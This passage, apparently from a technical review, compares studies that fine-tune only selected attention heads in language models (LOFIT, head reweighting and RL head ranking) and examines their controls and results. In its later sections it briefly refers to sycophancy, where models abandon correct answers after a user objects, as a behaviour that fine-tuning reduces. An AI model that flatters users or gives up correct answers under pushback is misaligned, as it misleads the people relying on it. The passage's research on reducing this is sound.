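2. Discard the factors. For each chosen head, train a vector v and add it to the output at every token, so that z becomes z + v.

The researchers used 500 or fewer training examples per task and started from base models, unlike Chen and colleagues. The tasks were TruthfulQA, MQuAKE (reasoning from an invented fact) and CLUTRR (working out family relationships). Average accuracy over the three tasks and three models was about 38.5% with no training, 69.4% after training random heads and 73.4% after training the selected heads, which were about 3% of the total. Training random heads again produced most of the gain from training selected heads, in this case 89% of it.

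Yin and colleagues also ran a control that is rare in this literature, selecting heads for one task and training the vectors on another. The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA, where the choice of heads mattered most.

| Model | No training | Heads for TruthfulQA | Heads for MQuAKE | Heads for CLUTRR | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5% | 60.5% | 54.7% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4% | 58.1% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 46.6% |
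| Llama 2-13B | 29.1% | 56.7% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 54.3% |

On TruthfulQA, heads chosen for another task did no better than random ones in the two smaller models and worse than random in the largest. This is good evidence that the selection picks up something specific to truthfulness, not just heads that are easy to train. But on CLUTRR, how the heads were chosen made almost no difference, and random heads scored highest in Llama 2-13B. The researchers used DPO for TruthfulQA and SFT for the other tasks, so the tasks also differ in training method.

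LOFIT roughly matched LoRA on these tasks when it trained 10% of heads. Its average was 1.2 points lower in Gemma-7B, and 1.5 and 0.5 points higher in the two Llama models. The paper reports that LOFIT trains 20 to 200 times fewer parameters than other efficient methods. The difference from LoRA appears even larger in the paper's counts for Llama 2-7B, which are about 12,000 parameters for LOFIT and 4.19 million for LoRA. Including the factors from the first step, which the final model doesn't use, raises LOFIT's total to about 3% of LoRA's.

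In LOFIT, as with steering a style head, adding v has the same effect as adding a fixed vector, W_O v, directly to the residual stream. The choice of head determines only the layer and the limited set of directions that vector can take. LOFIT therefore finds good places to add a constant, which need not be the heads that the model uses for the task. This makes the result weaker evidence about heads than the small number of parameters suggests.

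### One number per head

Multiplying a head's output preserves more of what the head already does. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a single number β for each head and replaces the head's output h with (1 + β)h. A β of 1 doubles the head's contribution, and a β of −1 removes it. Training can change the strength of a head's contribution but not where the head attends or what it copies.

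The researchers tested this on six text-classification tasks, such as spotting phishing links and judging the sentiment of film reviews. With ten training examples, reweighting averaged 75.0% over four models, compared with 71.2% for the best of three other efficient methods. With 100 examples, reweighting scored 82.7% and LoRA 83.1%, and with about 300 or more, the other methods did better.

To see how many heads the method needs, they added a penalty that drives most β values to zero. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 heads, changing one head raised accuracy on phishing links by about two points, and changing five raised it by about four. Changing more heads generally raised accuracy further, so the sparsity came from the penalty, not the task. Fine-tuning was unnecessary for the phishing task, since the model scored 88.4% with 100 labelled examples in the prompt, compared with 84.0% for reweighting.

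Across four of the tasks, two heads in layer 15 consistently received large positive values, while most of the other altered heads changed for only one. Removing the two shared heads lowered average accuracy from 70.7% to 66.8%, and doubling them raised it to 71.7%. Oikarinen and colleagues think these heads help the model learn from examples in the prompt. Another head, in layer 14, was strengthened substantially only for phishing links, where it attended almost entirely to the word "Phishing" in the labels.

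It is plausible that a few heads are shared and a larger number are specialised, but the study does not compare the selected heads with random ones. Classification is also an easy case, because the whole answer is a single word. The researchers expect the method to work less well on tasks that need fine control over the output, and writing in a conversational style is one of those tasks.

### Reinforcement learning on half the heads

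Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, applied the idea to RL. They score each head by its gradient norm,

G(h) = ‖∂L/∂θ_h‖,

where L is the training loss and θ_h stands for the head's weights. If training takes very small gradient steps and updates only a set of heads, the loss initially falls at a rate equal to the sum of G(h)² over that set. For example, training two heads with norms of 4 and 3 lowers the loss at a rate of 16 + 9 = 25. Training only the first gives a rate of 16, or 64% of the speed. Picking the heads with the highest norms therefore gives the fastest start for a given number of heads. The score measures how quickly changing a head would help, not whether the head already controls the behaviour.

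The researchers trained half of the heads in two Qwen3 models, or 10% to 12% of each model's weights. The table shows accuracy on the tests closest to the training data.

| Model and task | Before | Top half | Random half | Bottom half | All attention | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics | 26.6% | 36.7% | 38.6% | 30.9% | 33.1% | 35.3% |
| 1.7B, instructions | 41.7% | 57.3% | 51.6% | 47.0% | 59.4% | 54.6% |
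| 1.7B, coding | 53.7% | 59.5% | 58.5% | 57.8% | 58.2% | 61.6% |
| 4B, mathematics | 42.4% | 56.9% | 53.3% | 50.8% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| 4B, instructions | 50.5% | 60.7% | 56.3% | 52.5% | 56.2% | 59.2% |
| 4B, coding | 64.6% | 69.8% | 66.7% | 67.1% | 65.1% | 66.4% |

Training the top half of the heads beat training the whole model in four of six cases, although whole-model training used a learning rate one-third as high. The top half beat the random half in five of six cases, by an average of 2.65 points over all six. The random half still produced 74% of the top half's gain, and even the bottom half produced 43%. On tests further from the training data, the top half led the random half by an average of 3.0 points, but most of that lead came from one coding result in which training the random half made the model worse. Without that result, the average lead was 0.6 points.

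These margins are uncertain. The figures for the top half are averages of three runs, with a standard deviation of up to 3.8 points, and the paper gives no standard deviation for the random half. The random heads also came in equal numbers from every layer, whereas the ranking could favour some layers, so part of the top half's lead may come from choosing better layers rather than better heads. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* raises a further objection, that it would be no surprise if researchers could produce any behaviour they wanted by editing half of a model's heads.

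The rankings were very similar across tasks. Rank correlations between tasks were 0.88 to 0.96, close to the 0.93 to 0.98 between different samples of a single task. In LOFIT, however, heads chosen for one task often failed on another. Both results can hold because LOFIT uses only the top 3% of heads, which can differ between tasks even when the correlation over all heads is high. A general ranking could also reflect how strongly the loss responds to each head's weights whatever the task, in which case we could learn little from it about what the heads do.

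Shi and colleagues then trained one skill after another on separate halves of the heads. In one run, the 4B model learned mathematics in the top half and instruction following in the bottom half. Resetting the top half to its original weights lowered mathematics accuracy from 60.0% to about 42.6%, almost exactly where it had started, while instruction following rose by 0.8 points. Each skill depended on the half it was trained in. Training can evidently put a skill in whichever heads researchers choose, so finding it there afterwards is no evidence that unrestricted training would have put it there.

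### Where unrestricted training would go

Training only selected heads shows that changing them is enough to produce the new behaviour, but not that ordinary fine-tuning uses them. Suppose a model will open politely once training raises that opening's score by three points, and 1,000 heads are equally able to contribute. Unrestricted training might add 0.003 points through each head, so any 60 heads would supply 0.18 points, or 6% of the change. If a researcher freezes the other 940, training can add 0.05 points through each of the 60, which supplies all three points and makes the model just as polite.

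This is a practical concern because Shi and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient. A head with a small gradient can therefore change about as much as one with a large gradient when both are trained. That would fit the even spread of weight changes that Mukherjee and colleagues found after DPO and RL.

Recovering a behaviour by training only one part of a model doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning puts the behaviour there. Chen, Perin and colleagues recovered all of a chat model's gains on safety and toxicity by retraining only the final output matrix of its base model, which contains no attention heads. Ordinary fine-tuning had changed the rest of the network too.

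Training randomly chosen heads as a control tests whether the selection matters, and training heads selected for another task tests whether the selection is specific to the behaviour. Training a similar number of MLP weights with all heads frozen would test whether attention matters at all.

| Study | Random heads | Heads from another task | MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, five draws | No | No |
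| Yin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Only compared rankings | No |

Chen and colleagues came closest to the last control when they trained one MLP block together with the 64 chosen heads. Adding the MLP block slightly lowered the share of correct answers kept, from 86.7% to 84.8%, and lowered accuracy before the objection from 47.0% to 43.6%. They did not train the MLP block alone, so we can't tell what it could have done without the heads. That would have been a reasonably fair comparison, since one MLP block in Llama-2-13B has about 212 million weights and the 64 heads have 168 million.

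Even a full set of controls would only compare restricted runs with one another. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* notes that researchers often check where a function is located by editing that location, and restricted training is a more powerful version of the same check. Testing what ordinary fine-tuning uses requires a model whose weights were all free to change. Chen and colleagues took such a model, deleted a random 98.7% of the weight changes that full SFT had made, and multiplied the rest by about 78. The model kept 84.3% of its correct answers, compared with 84.1% before the deletion, so no small set of individual weights was essential. But random deletion leaves some changes in every head, so it cannot show which heads mattered.

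Resetting only the 64 chosen heads in that model would have been a more direct test. If full SFT had reduced sycophancy through those heads, resetting them should have brought it back, and resetting 64 random heads should have had much less effect. Shi and colleagues used such resets only after restricted training. None of the four studies trained the same heads on the same task by two different methods, so they do not show whether heads that work well for SFT would also work well for RL.
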